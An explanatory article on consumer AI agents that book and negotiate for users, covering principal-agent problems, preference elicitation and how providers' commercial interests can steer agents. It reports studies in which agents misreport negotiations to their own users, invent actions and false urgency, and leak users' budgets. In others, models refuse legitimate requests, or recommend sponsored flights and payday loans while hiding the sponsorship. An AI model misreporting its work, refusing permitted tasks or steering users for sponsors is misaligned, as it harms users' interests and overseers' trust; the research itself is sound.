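# Personal AI agents that negotiate and book for their users: whom they serve, and who gets scarce places

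## Personal agents and the people they deal with

A personal agent is AI software that takes actions for one person, such as booking a table, buying shoes or haggling over a phone bill. A chatbot can recommend a restaurant, but a personal agent also makes the reservation. These agents reached ordinary consumers in the United States in the autumn of 2026, and they revive two problems much older than computing: how to be sure that someone acting for you is serving your interests, and who should get something when there isn't enough for everyone who wants it.

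### One booking from request to confirmation

Suppose a user asks for a quiet table for four on Friday at about eight, at no more than $60 a head. The agent turns the request into a set of conditions and fills the gaps from the data the user has let it access. The user's calendar might show a meeting across town until half past seven, and an old email might show that one guest doesn't eat meat. Muse, the agent that Meta launched in September 2026, links to calendars, email and the reservation service OpenTable, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks*.

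Then the agent searches, and how it reaches a restaurant depends on what the restaurant or its booking service offers. According to InfoCity's *Meta выпустила ИИ-агента Muse для повседневных задач* (2026), Muse uses a connector if Meta has built one for the service. If not, but the service has a public API (an interface through which programs exchange data), Muse can set up a connection with credentials that the user supplies. Otherwise, it uses the website through a browser, much as a person would. The agent may be dealing with a web form, a member of staff, or an agent that the restaurant runs.

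The agent then proposes one or two of its candidates. It may have dropped the restaurant the user would have liked best, without telling the user, because the only table there was at 9:45.

The last step is approval. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse draws up a plan and goes ahead once the user authorises it, while a separate agent named Sentinel helps to stop it doing anything online that the user has not approved. Meta requires explicit approval for purchases, so Muse must ask the user before paying a restaurant deposit. It is less clear whether it must ask before making a free reservation. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Muse checks in before anything "sensitive or important", and Meta largely decides what that covers. Once the restaurant confirms, the agent can put the dinner in the calendar.

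Four kinds of party have a stake in this dinner. The user wants to eat. The provider, here Meta, is the company that builds or runs the agent and sets its defaults. The restaurant is the counterparty, meaning the person, business or agent on the other side of a deal. Outsiders are people who are affected by the agent's actions but are neither its user nor its counterparty, such as the couple who opened the same booking page a minute later and found Friday full, or the guest whose diet the agent passed on to the kitchen.

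Economists call the person for whom an agent acts its principal. A personal agent's principal is normally its user, but the literature often uses the word more widely. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, counts anyone who deploys an agent as a principal, including a shop with a sales bot.

### The principal-agent problem

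An estate agent on a 2 percent commission earns $200 more from a sale that brings in $10,000 more. If the extra $10,000 would take three more weekends of viewings, the estate agent has a reason to recommend today's offer, and the seller can't easily tell whether the recommendation is honest. This is the principal-agent problem, which arises only when the agent knows or does things that the principal (here the seller) cannot observe, and the two have different aims. The secrecy would do little harm if their aims coincided, and a principal who could see everything could correct the agent or find another.

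Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the principal-agent framework to AI. No contract covers every case, because the principal can monitor the agent only imperfectly. This leads to two problems. An agent may slack or serve itself when nobody is watching (moral hazard), and a principal may be unable to tell good agents from bad ones before choosing one (adverse selection).

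Software can also fail to serve its user, though not for all the same reasons as a human agent. Muse does not get bored of viewings, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no satisfaction from being paid. But the user has to put her wishes into words and the software has to interpret them, and either step can go wrong without anyone acting in bad faith. The provider also has its own revenue to consider. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for the providers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve while its user believes that it works for her alone.

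The hidden half of the problem is arguably worse with software than with the estate agent. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* describes a hypothetical customer who is happy with the price that an agent found but can't see how the company designed the agent, whether the offer was the best available, whether the agent had an incentive to favour sponsored products, or whether it will keep her information private. The approval step doesn't fix this, because it shows the user only the restaurant that the agent chose and not the forty that it rejected. She could check by repeating the search herself, but then she would lose the time that she used the agent to save. Stocker and Lehr add that the better an agent serves its user, the more she trusts and depends on it, and the more exposed she is if it stops serving her.

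### Dividing a surplus and competing for a place

How much harm a badly aligned agent does, and to whom, depends on what kind of transaction it is in.

A user wants a second-hand piano and would pay at most $900 for it, which is her reservation price. The seller's reservation price is the least he would accept, say $700. The $200 gap is the surplus, and bargaining divides it. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 900 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 700, so their gains always add up to 200. A price of $850 gives the buyer $50 of the surplus and the seller $150, and both are better off than with no deal. If the buyer valued the piano at only $650, there would be no surplus, and no price would suit both.

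So in bargaining both sides want a deal, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. An agent can help the buyer by finding a seller she would never have found and by pushing the price down towards $700. It can also hurt her. If it reveals that she would pay $900, it has probably given away most of her share of the gain from the deal. Experiments can measure how much the quality of each side's agent shifts the price.

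If sixty parties want a table at eight on Friday at a restaurant with ten tables, and the restaurant does not raise its prices enough to make fifty of them give up, each table is a scarce place. A scarce place is one that more people want than can have, at a price that does not rise to match demand. Appointments, test dates and class spots can also be scarce places. The allocation rule is the procedure that determines who gets a place. It may be first come, first served, a lottery, or a judgement of who needs the place most. An auction would also be an allocation rule, with places going to the highest bidders.

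An agent that watches a restaurant's booking page all night may well get its user a table, but it doesn't add any tables. If sixty parties want ten tables, fifty will go without, whether or not anyone uses an agent. There are some gains, since an agent may fill a late cancellation that would have left a table empty, or steer its user to a half-empty restaurant that she likes just as much. Otherwise, when an agent gets its user a table, someone who had no part in the deal goes without.

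Many real transactions combine a contest and a bargain. When a flat has thirty applicants and a negotiable rent, the applicants compete for the place, and the winner then bargains with the landlord over the surplus. The distinction still matters, because the argument that agents make everyone better off can be true of the bargain but not of the contest.

### The economists' case for delegation

The most developed argument of that kind starts from Ronald Coase's 1937 observation that using a market has costs. People have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Most of these transaction costs are human labour. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could perform these tasks at very low marginal cost.

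On this account, people want an agent only for its results. They delegate either because the agent decides better than they would, or because it decides about as well, possibly even a little worse, for far less effort. The second reason is easy to overlook. A user who accepts a slightly duller restaurant to save half an hour may have made a sensible trade.

The clearest gain is in search. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes in parallel and keep watching for weeks, which makes some searches worthwhile that nobody would have bothered with before. Agents can also help users compare offers, at the expense of firms that profit from customers' mistakes. Many people choose phone contracts that do not fit how much they use their phones, and an agent that calculated which contract fit best would take that profit away. When haggling, people tend to settle early because their time is short. An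 agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can run many negotiations at once and start very early. The paper gives the example of an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

Personal agents might also make negotiations fairer. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who trade every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent with experience from millions of transactions could give every user the negotiating power of a frequent trader. People with money can already hire brokers and assistants, so a cheap agent would most help people who can't.

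All of this is theory, and the paper treats the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. It also supplies some of the best reasons for doubt. Many economists expected the internet to wipe out price differences between sellers, and largely it did not. Where products differ from one another, cheaper search can even raise prices, and firms may respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare. Cheap action also causes congestion. If an agent can write a tailored job application for next to nothing, employers may face a flood of them, spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person. The case for delegation is therefore much stronger for comparison and bargaining than for scarce places. (One of the five authors, Andrey Fradkin, worked for Amazon when the paper came out. Amazon has an obvious stake in how other companies' agents shop, though the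 paper presents its views as the authors' own.)

### What people use in late 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, went viral in January 2026 but took some technical knowledge to run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you*. Meta's Muse, which doesn't require that knowledge, launched on 8 September for adults in the United States. It is available in its own phone apps, on the web and inside WhatsApp, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent* reports that subscribers get more usage but no extra features. OpenAI's Dots followed on 29 September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists prices of $20 a month for business premium plans and from $100 for Pro plans. Dots can make travel arrangements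 and schedule meetings, but OpenAI's demonstration focused on office work, and one investment analyst thought the product was aimed more at professionals than at everyday consumers.

Muse spread quickly, with more than 2.5 million US downloads in about two weeks, according to an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower cited in the Los Angeles Times. TecnoAndroid's *Uber, gli agenti IA hanno prenotato solo 4 corse ad Halloween* reports that by November it had passed 10 million users in the United States and Canada, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said about a quarter of the people who had set it up used it every day. It was still unavailable in Europe. However, downloads only count installations, and daily users may just be asking for things like dinner ideas. Trust is also limited. In a survey of 1,500 US consumers by the investment bank Oppenheimer, cited by International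 Business Times Australia, 58 percent said they would not share passwords with any AI agent.

Agents account for very few of the orders and bookings that companies receive. In the week of Halloween, Uber's busiest of October, agents booked four rides and placed about 500 orders on Uber Eats, the company's food delivery service, out of roughly 320 million trips and orders, or fewer than two in a million. The agent counts come from Uber's earnings call of 4 November. The total is consistent with the quarterly results in Uber (2026), which show 4,061 million trips from July to September, or about 312 million a week. DoorDash, another delivery company, reported several hundred agent orders, and Airbnb reported a negligible share of bookings, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*. That article mistakenly calls all of Uber's 320 million trips and orders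 "car rides".

These counts may be somewhat too low, since a company can count only the agents it recognises. Amazon, which blocked Muse from its shop in September, alleged that Muse did not identify itself as an AI agent. But undercounting would have to be enormous to explain such small counts, and blocked access does not explain them either, at least at Uber. Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026) notes that Uber has tools for developers to connect outside services to its platform, although agents cannot book rides everywhere.

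A better explanation is that there is hardly any transaction cost left to remove. Booking a ride in the Uber app takes 50 seconds on average and reordering a favourite meal takes 90, according to company figures in etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, offered another reason, which is that many people like researching their own trips. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) had anticipated this objection in their workshop slides for *The Coasean Singularity?*, alluding to Kurt Vonnegut's essay about enjoying a trip to buy an envelope.

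None of this is strong evidence against the economists' argument, because Shahidi and colleagues expected people to adopt agents first where the stakes are high, there are many possible counterparties and the options take a lot of work to judge, as with homes and jobs. It does weaken the claim that people already leave their everyday purchases to software. Booking a popular restaurant falls between these cases. Making the reservation takes a minute, but finding a free table can take days of checking for cancellations, which an agent can do while its user sleeps.

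## How a user's wishes reach the agent

An agent that checks for cancellations all night is useful only if it can identify the ones its user would want. Mistakes are more serious with a doctor's appointment, where they can mean weeks more pain, than with a restaurant booking, where they spoil an evening.

### From a request to a booking

Suppose a woman with a painful knee types, "Get me a doctor's appointment as soon as possible. I can't travel far." Both parts of this request are vague. "As soon as possible" could mean the first slot with any doctor, or the first with her own doctor, whom she would wait three more days to see. "Far" doesn't give a distance, and distance may not be the problem. She may be able to manage a 40-minute bus ride but not a ten-minute walk uphill from the stop, and it may not occur to her that this matters.

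The agent fills gaps in the user's request with stored data. Her email shows that she went to a hospital 25 miles away four times last year, so the agent may conclude that 25 miles is still acceptable, although she can no longer drive. An empty Tuesday in her calendar may mean that she is free, or that she looks after her grandson every Tuesday and has never needed to write it down.

What she said and what the agent inferred now have to become something that software can act on. This is usually a prompt, meaning a written instruction for a language model, but it can also be a scoring formula. Baarslag, Alan and colleagues, in *An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management*, used a formula in 2017 that is still a good illustration. Their agent valued each possible deal as a weighted sum:

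value = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ

Each *e* rates the deal on one issue, each *w* is the weight given to that issue's importance, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the appointment agent gives speed a weight of 0.7 and nearness a weight of 0.3. A clinic 25 miles away with a slot tomorrow rates 1.0 for speed and 0.1 for nearness, so its value is 0.73. A clinic two miles away with a slot next week rates 0.5 and 1.0, so its value is 0.65. Because a weighted sum lets speed make up for distance, the agent picks the clinic 25 miles away, even though she can't get there and an earlier slot is no use to her.

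An agent can also mistakenly turn a user's mild preference into a strict rule. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In one, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents hardened preferences like this in about 17 percent of runs in which they could consult a user, compared with 3 percent when they had only a written description of what the user wanted. This had almost no relationship with how well the agent did, though it might pass for a tactic in haggling. It could do harm when an agent is looking for an appointment. If "I'd prefer a morning" becomes "mornings only", the agent will pass over an afternoon slot tomorrow.

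The agent also needs to know the limits of its authority. The soonest appointment might be at a private clinic that charges $180, and the user hasn't said how much she is willing to pay. She also has an appointment with her own doctor in three weeks, and hasn't said whether the agent may cancel it if an earlier one turns up elsewhere. The agent needs limits on what it discloses, too. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that an agent must share to do its task from information that the other side could exploit. The clinic needs to know her date of birth and her symptoms. But if the agent volunteers that she would pay $180 to be seen quickly, the clinic has less reason to look for a cheaper slot.

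Someone also has to decide when the agent must stop and ask the user. A rule like Muse's, which covers purchases, might never apply to a doctor's appointment, since booking one often costs nothing at the time. But asking every time can lose the user an appointment. If a cancellation opens a slot at 2 a.m. and she replies at 7, another patient may have taken it.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

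A user can't put everything she wants into a request, however long she makes it. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra treat a prompt as a contract between the user and her agent, which is incomplete like any other contract. When the agent is human, a commission can make up for some of the gaps, but a model fills them according to objectives that the user can't inspect. Imas and colleagues call this problem "specification hazard".

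A user's instructions may also be incomplete because she doesn't yet know what she prefers. She may not know whether she would give up her own doctor to be seen five days sooner until she learns that this is the choice. Baarslag and colleagues make a similar point about privacy. People struggle to say what keeping a piece of data private is worth to them, but find it easier to compare two complete offers. To give the agent complete instructions, she would have to know in advance what it will find, in which case she would have little need for it.

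Most gaps in a user's instructions do no harm, but the user can't tell beforehand which ones will matter. If every nearby clinic is equally good, for example, it doesn't matter that she didn't rank them.

### Interviews, learned preferences, hard limits and approval

The most obvious remedy is for the agent to ask more questions at the start. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which agents traded people's belongings, the model Claude first interviewed each participant about their items, asking prices and negotiating style. Pan and colleagues measured the benefit of such conversations against a baseline agent that had a full written description of its user's preferences. The agent's payout was 13.7 percent higher on average when it could consult the user throughout, and 7 percent higher when the user took part only in the opening conversation.

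This is a little surprising, because the user knew nothing beyond what was in the written description. The gain seems to come partly from harder bargaining, since agents with a user conceded in smaller steps and usually opened with bolder offers. It was about 36 percent in a simple game of buying and selling, and roughly zero in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods. Booking a medical appointment looks more like those two games, because it involves trade-offs between date, distance and doctor. The users were also language models, so unlike people they had fixed preferences and did not get bored.

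Real users tire of software that keeps asking them what they want. Remmelt (2020) calls this "elicitation fatigue" in *Delegated agents in practice*, a speculative forum post. Saving effort is one of the two reasons Shahidi and colleagues give for delegating at all, and a user who answers questions for fifteen minutes to avoid a ten-minute phone call saves none.

An agent that learns preferences from past choices might not need to interview its user. Baarslag and colleagues tested this with people who negotiated on their own phones over sharing their real contacts, messages and photos for money. Three survey questions assigned each person to a privacy type, and the agent started from the decisions that people of that type had made in an earlier study. It negotiated a deal, which the user could accept or try to improve by hand, and updated its model after each round. The agent captured users'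 preferences well and did not leave them less satisfied, but it also did not reduce the bother to them, which had been the main attraction. The study dates from 2017, and current models can draw on far more data, but learning still works best for choices that people make often. Few people book enough knee appointments for an agent to find a pattern, and the appointments in her email misled her agent.

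Ordinary software outside the model can enforce hard limits by checking each action before it goes through. A payment card with a $50 cap declines a $180 charge whatever the model outputs, and a booking tool with a list of four permitted clinics rejects any other clinic. A limit in the prompt works only if the model follows it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a car seller who tells her agent that she would accept no less than $12,000. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent reveals it, then agrees to $11,500 when he threatens to walk away.

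Hard limits are rigid. An agent would reject even the perfect clinic next door to the user if it fell outside a limit. Software can easily check a price or an address, but not whether the user can manage the walk from the bus stop. A limit also doesn't help the agent choose well among the options it permits.

Asking for the user's approval before the agent commits can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw. If the agent proposed a clinic 25 miles away, for example, the user could refuse it. However, people who receive many requests for consent tend to stop reading them. Baarslag and colleagues note that people almost never read the privacy policies they accept. Pan and colleagues simulated an inattentive user who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", and found that the payout was no better than with no user at all.

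Even an attentive user depends on what the agent tells her. In the same experiments, users had to consent to the final deal but couldn't see the messages between the two agents. In about 13 percent of runs, the agent misreported the negotiation to its own user, such as by giving the wrong figure for an offer or leaving out an important alternative. With invented actions and false urgency included, the rate ranged from 50 percent of runs for Claude Haiku 4.5 to under 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Another GPT-5.6 model judged the transcripts, so the ranking deserves some caution. Misleading users didn't help the agents get better deals. Because the agent's summary may be wrong, an approval screen also needs to show the clinic's own confirmation, with the address and price.

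The most cautious option is for the agent only to search and the user to make every decision. Smith reports in *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* that Jiaxin Pei, who works on consumer agents, recommends something close to this for now. With this approach, the woman with the bad knee would miss her 2 a.m. cancellation. She would probably do better to list four clinics she can reach, let the agent take any free-to-book slot there within five days, and have it ask her about everything else. This takes her a few minutes, and it works only if she knows which clinics she can reach.

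### Whether agents pursue the wishes they receive

All these remedies work only if an agent that knows what its user wants will try to get it. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents do this by giving them the user's preferences directly. In its calendar task, the agent receives an exact score for how much the user likes each time slot, and another agent with the reverse preferences asks for a meeting. In the shopping task, the agent knows the most its user will pay and bargains with a seller's agent over one product.

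The main measure, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its user. For a purchase it is:

(buyer's reservation price − price paid) ÷ (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price)

The piano buyer who paid $850, and so got $50 of a $200 surplus, would score 0.25. A separate measure, due diligence, compares the agent's steps with those of a simple, competent procedure, such as checking the calendar before replying or making a counter-offer before conceding. This separates skill from luck, since an agent that accepts the first offer will occasionally get a good deal.

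Microsoft Research tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on scheduling meetings and shopping for users. The models nearly always booked the meeting or closed the deal, but in the shopping task the seller got almost the whole surplus. GPT-4.1 neither prepared nor pushed back in 95 percent of the shopping runs. The other three usually prepared and pushed back but still got poor prices.

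The agents did better at scheduling, but it is unclear by how much. Microsoft Research reports that they settled below the midpoint on average, but also that more than half of the calendar runs combined a score of at least 0.5 with a careful process. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was 90 percent. Both results can be true only if many of the good scores were at or just above 0.5, or if the results come from different versions of the test. An explicit instruction to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in shopping, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

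In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, also from Microsoft Research, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models give so much away because of how companies train them. Training rewards a model for being open, agreeable and quick to reach consensus, which is pleasant in a conversation with the user but costs the user money when the model bargains with a seller. The researchers retrained a small model with 4 billion parameters on bargaining and scheduling games. The share of its opening offers as a buyer that were below its target price rose from 3 to 78 percent. A single version trained on all six games averaged 0.627 on the researchers' scale of results for the user, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613. The weakness therefore seems to come from training, and fixing it may not require a bigger model.

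Capable agents don't seem to be reliably discreet either. Huang and colleagues tested whether agents protected information that the other side could exploit. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints. Training small models against a simulated opponent cut their leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges.

An agent can also be too guarded. Li and Shi ran 13 models through conversations in which the agent had to protect its user's secrets but still do what she asked. Nine models failed in fewer than a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused legitimate requests. An agent might, for example, refuse to summarise a user's own notes for her. A prompt with seven rules about loyalty did not remove the conflict, because changes that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells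 agents that negotiate bills by phone.) Similarly, an agent booking a medical appointment could keep its user's symptoms so private that the clinic can't tell how urgent her case is.

These are simulations, and the calendar task involves more conflict than most real scheduling. A clinic wants to fill its slots, not to give the patient the one she likes least, and it may be happy to give her the early one at the nearby branch. The shopping results are more worrying because buyers and sellers really do have opposing interests on price.

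### Skill at asking

If everyone bargains through the same AI agent, people who bargain badly should catch up with people who bargain well. Imas and colleagues tested this with a used 2020 Toyota Camry that the seller could trade in for $18,000 and the buyer could get from a dealer for $22,000. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's agent, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. Each person's bonus depended on the average surplus their two agents won, so everybody had the same goal. Other participants negotiated over the same car themselves, in real time.

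The results varied at least as much between agents as between people negotiating for themselves. Users' measured personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about who wrote their prompts. The text of the prompts, converted into numbers that represent its content, explained 63 percent. Better models made little difference. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. Some effects of gender and personality were the opposite of those in negotiations between people, so a person who does badly face to face may do well through an agent.

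A carefully written prompt can still fail if the user is wrong about what works. In February 2025, researchers held an international competition for negotiating agents, and many entrants assumed that a ruthless one would win. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations (2025)*, the paper on the competition, suggests this may be because models learn from human writing and so respond to warmth as people do.

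The car experiment probably overstates how much prompt-writing matters in a consumer product. Participants had to write an entire bargaining strategy, while a Muse user types a sentence and Meta supplies most of the rest. But participants were given their goals, so the experiment didn't test the harder skill of working out what you want. The woman with the bad knee, for example, has to realize for herself that the hill matters more than the distance.

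An agent can make up for some of what its user doesn't know. It could ask every clinic about its cancellation list, as experienced patients already do, and ask every user with a bad knee about stairs and hills. The agent's provider could also give every user's agent Microsoft Research's instruction to push for the best outcome, at almost no cost. These steps would make the result depend less on how well the user asks and more on what the provider has decided the agent should ask and do.

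## How the provider's interests affect the agent's choices

A provider decides what its agent asks, where it searches and which option it proposes, and some of those decisions earn the provider more than others. Stocker and Lehr call an agent that secretly serves other parties, such as its provider or advertisers, a "double agent", a term they take from earlier writing by Richard Whitt and Bruce Schneier. The user has no reason to check or replace such an agent, because she thinks she alone controls it.

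The agent can serve the provider's interests without breaking any instruction. A request for a good hotel under $250 has dozens of acceptable answers, and the provider can profit from which one the agent picks.

### Two hotels and a commission

Suppose a user wants a room for one night. Hotel A costs $180 and pays the agent's provider nothing. Hotel B pays the provider 10 percent of the price. B is on a quieter street, and this user would pay $20 more for that, so B is the better choice for her if it costs less than $200, and A is better if B costs more.

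The provider has to consider that she might find out and stop using the agent. Say it expects to earn $100 from her in future, and the chance of losing her rises by half a percentage point for every dollar that B costs more than A. If *d* is the difference in price, steering her to B pays the provider when

0.10 × (180 + *d*) > 100 × 0.005 × *d*

which is when *d* is less than $45. So if the difference is between $20 and $45, the provider gains from a booking that makes its user worse off. With B at $210, for example, the provider collects $21 and expects to lose $15 in future business, while the user is $10 worse off.

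The limit is as low as $45 only because the user might notice, and she is less likely to notice if the agent books B without showing her A. Suppose the chance of losing her then rises by only 0.2 percentage points per dollar of difference. Steering is then profitable until the difference reaches $180, when B costs twice as much as A. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why hiding the rejected options matters so much.

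Hotels may also pay more for an agent that is better at steering users to them. In the model in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), sellers compete for favoured treatment by offering a commission on each sale, and the platform earns more when that treatment is more likely to produce a sale. An agent may be more likely to produce one than a search engine because it can make the booking itself, rather than only put a hotel at the top of a list.

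Charging every hotel the same commission rate would not remove the incentive entirely, because 10 percent of an expensive room is more than 10 percent of a cheap one. However, a user whose booking earns the provider a commission hasn't necessarily lost anything. In *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026), a platform can raise its commission income by changing the mix of products that buyers see, without making them worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform that runs its own shopping agent, and finds conditions in which the platform gains at buyers' expense and others in which both gain.

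### Where the provider's interests enter

The most direct method is to tell the model whom to favour. A provider can name the preferred hotels in one sentence of the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. The provider could also train the preference into the model, which would leave no written instruction to find. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) lists removing sponsored content from a trained model among the field's unsolved problems. The user would see only a recommendation with plausible reasons. She probably wouldn't notice the agent getting worse at other tasks, either. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks.

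An instruction can also affect what the agent asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated a shop with two pairs of headphones. The agent asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more, but left out the feature on which the sponsor's rival was stronger, so an honest answer favored the sponsor's pair. Across 40 cases covering various products, such questions raised the sponsored product's share of choices from 40 to 70 percent. This is weak evidence about real shops, since the users and products were invented and Li had to order the model to ask one-sided questions. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit, had no effect.

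With paid placement, sellers pay for a position near the top of the results that the agent reads. The user sees what the agent picked, but not that it came from a sponsored slot. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low-effort setting bought the best product every time when the shop had no sponsored slots, but 63.3 percent of the time when the shop added them, even though they were labeled. Moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 in 60 runs. In this test, the bias came from the shop's interests, not the provider's. But a company that runs both the shop and the agent can steer users through the shop's rankings without changing the agent.

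Self-preferencing means steering a user towards the provider's own products or those of its paying partners. The best measurements come from agents that write software. In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude chose the developer kit from its maker, Anthropic, over OpenAI's more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's kit essentially always. Codex mostly switched when told that the rival's product was better, but Claude did not. This could happen without either company intending it, since a model's training data may simply have included more of its maker's code. The user gets a working program either way, and doesn't learn whether the other kit would have suited her better.

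Default partners can have a similar effect even if nobody pays for it. Because Muse links to OpenTable, a restaurant on another booking service may be harder for the agent to reach, and so may come up less often. The booking would go smoothly, and the user wouldn't see which restaurants the agent passed over.

A provider can also block sources. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports that developers at the Future Society found the New York Times, the BBC and the Guardian on Muse's list of blocked sites, alongside pornography and spam. The list reportedly did not include 295 publishers with agreements, such as Fox News and CNN. When the agent tries a blocked address, it receives a message that cites security reasons and suggests another source. This account is second-hand and unconfirmed. Meta may be respecting the wishes of publishers who don't want AI companies' software on their sites, though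 that would not explain why the message cites security. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites that block such software rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent by May 2025.

A provider can at least tell the user about such a gap. Otherwise, someone who asks for restaurants in London won't know that the Guardian's critics are missing from the answer. In a test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI browsers sneak past blockers and paywalls*, ChatGPT and Perplexity both replied that they couldn't open an article because its publisher had blocked them.

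The provider may also profit from the user's data after the booking. An agent that arranges a user's trips learns when she travels, with whom, and roughly what she will pay. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for AI (Stanford HAI), warns that providers could use such data for advertising and product design. It adds that an agent with access to many accounts can infer things the user never disclosed, such as illness or money trouble. The user cannot see what the company does with her data after she grants access.

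Finally, a provider can save money by giving people on cheaper plans a cheaper model, or less computing time per request. The user still gets a confident answer and can't tell what a longer search would have found. The agent may also be easier to steer. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that the order of listings affected shopping agents' choices mainly when the agents used less reasoning effort. Muse's paid plans reportedly add only more usage, not a better model or more computing time per request.

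### Experiments with sponsored products

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant whose owner had deals with certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the assistant to favour those airlines but did not order it to. The assistant could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64 percent of the time when the user seemed well off and 49 percent when she seemed poor.

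In another test, the user asked for an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model still mentioned a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of cases on average.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on a travel blog, objects that the models were just following instructions, as a safe model should. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a richer user might well pay more for a better airline. The post is right that the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT or any other real service steers its users. But Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so differences in airline quality can't explain the overall result.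 The models also didn't simply follow instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests, it usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than it had without that instruction, in many cases over 90 percent of the time. A provider that takes sponsors' money therefore can't assume that telling the model to put users first will protect them.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on twelve models. The rate of sponsored recommendations averaged 47 percent for ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 53 percent for two older OpenAI models. For GPT-4o it was 45 percent, compared with about 71 percent in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model between the two studies. The exact rates don't mean much, because they depend on which other model graded the replies. The same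 replies from the open-weight models scored 47, 65 or 71 percent with different graders.

The size of the commission hardly mattered. Raising it from 1 to 20 percent changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. So the model mostly responded to whether the user could afford the more expensive flight, and did not weigh the provider's income as in the hotel example.

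That restraint disappeared when the sponsor was a lender. Maier and colleagues had a user describe financial distress to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 96 percent of trials.

These experiments measure what a model recommends, not whether people accept it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, either through a search page or by chatting with one of five models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. The detection score is the share of those guesses that were right, or zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

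| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chat's suggestions, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat model told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

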